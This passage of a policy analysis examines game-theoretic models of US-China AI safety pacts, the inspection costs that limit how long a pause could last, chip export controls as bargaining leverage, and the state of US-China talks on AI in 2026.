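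In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a pact works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears losing and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. High stakes make a deal easier in this example. If losing is only a quarter as bad, the laggard would accept a pact at any gap, but the leader would never offer one because a race is less threatening.

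Anthropic claims that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. In Stafford and Trager's model, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to agree but the leader less willing, which only partly supports this claim. Trump's stated reason for refusing to cooperate is the same one a leader in the model would have when the gap is too wide. Tighter chip controls could therefore make China more willing to sign an agreement and the United States less willing.

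In the model, sharing knowledge with the laggard can keep it out of the race where paying it would fail. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out, the gap keeps growing, and eventually the leader could stop paying without fear of a race. A laggard that foresees this never agrees to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to return to the race if the leader breaks the agreement.

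Chips that a Chinese company owns would have a similar effect, since they keep working after sales stop. Rented computing power would be more like a payment, because Washington could cut it off at any time. But sharing chips is riskier than sharing the knowledge in the model. The leader has already tested that knowledge, so it spares the laggard some mistakes, whereas chips would speed up whatever research China chose to do.

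The pact also requires the laggard to give up pursuing transformative AI, a far bigger concession than letting outsiders test its models. Stafford and Trager don't model safety spending, though they expect a pact would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology with states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Several of those states could have built one within a decade, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to offer something. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that the comparison has weaknesses. One historian denies that the treaty was such a bargain, and some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

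### How long an agreement would last

Gan's paper covers a different agreement, in which both countries stop improving capabilities, continue safety research and pay for inspections. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly resumed work on capabilities, the faster it could advance. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but 5.7 months after two years. This leaves each side less time to respond to cheating, so inspections must become more intensive and eventually cost more than the agreement is worth.

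In Gan's example, the agreement lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to almost 32 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign. If the follower makes a verified promise to match the leader's safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19, because cooperation then removes more of the danger. Safety terms can therefore help sustain an agreement as well as result from one.

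A large difference in compute helps such an agreement last, because a follower with few chips takes longer to catch up in secret. At China's actual share of compute, the agreement in Gan's example would last between 2.5 and 8 months, and with equal compute it could not begin. But a lead that improves the leader's chances in a race shortens the agreement. If the follower expected a race to give it 40% of the control over the future instead of half, it would gain less by cooperating and have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last under three months. Chip controls could change both the difference in compute and the follower's expected share, so it's unclear from the model whether they would help. All these durations depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

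### Chips as bargaining material

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips give Washington less leverage than American politicians assume. Smugglers get around the controls, developers such as DeepSeek do more with less hardware, and the benefits of AI depend increasingly on how widely a country uses it. The paper also calls American policy erratic. The Trump administration relaxed controls on chips such as the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them.

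Chatham House is mainly concerned with slowing China and says little about bargaining over safety. Its points also apply to such bargaining, because the value of an offer of chips depends on China's next best source of computing power and on whether China expects Washington to keep its word. A Chinese company that redesigned its safety testing in return for chips could lose them if Washington changed its rules again. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, which suggests it doesn't want to depend on American supplies.

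However, some evidence suggests that chips remain valuable to China. Anthropic quotes an executive at one of China's largest cloud companies who called the effect of obtaining restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The reported delays to Chinese models in November also suggest this. Chips probably give Washington leverage for now, but that leverage will shrink as Chinese production improves.

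Chatham House would rather combine several controls, including limits on who can use powerful models and cloud services. Governments could also use these in a bargain and adjust them more finely than chip sales. But access that the United States can withdraw at will has the same weakness as a payment in Stafford and Trager's model.

### Talks with China after the autumn meetings

Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that AI governance was likely to be on the agenda. The summit seems to have eased relations in general, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) contrasts that progress with Trump's position on AI. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) notes that Trump's wish to leave AI where it is differs even from Xi's position. On 29 September, Trump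 said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

China's public position is more favourable to cooperation. In Guancha's article, the Chinese foreign ministry calls for a global framework in which all countries take part, with the United Nations as the main channel. It also says that a few countries or companies can't solve the problem alone. Chinese agencies have also published version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its list of risks. None of this shows that China would accept inspections or limits on its own developers.

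Beijing objects to the chip controls and calls for cooperation on AI safety, but it doesn't seem to have publicly made that cooperation conditional on easing the controls. It may want to keep the issues separate, since offering safety commitments in return for chips would mean admitting how much it needs the chips.

Washington has not linked access to computing power with AI safety either. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that it announced the rule on rented computing power in mid-November, just as Trump was preparing to meet Xi again in Asia. The timing could have given Trump something to trade, but the meeting seems to have produced no agreement on AI safety. Because officials decide applications under the new rule case by case, they could in principle approve more computing power for Chinese companies that let outsiders test their models.
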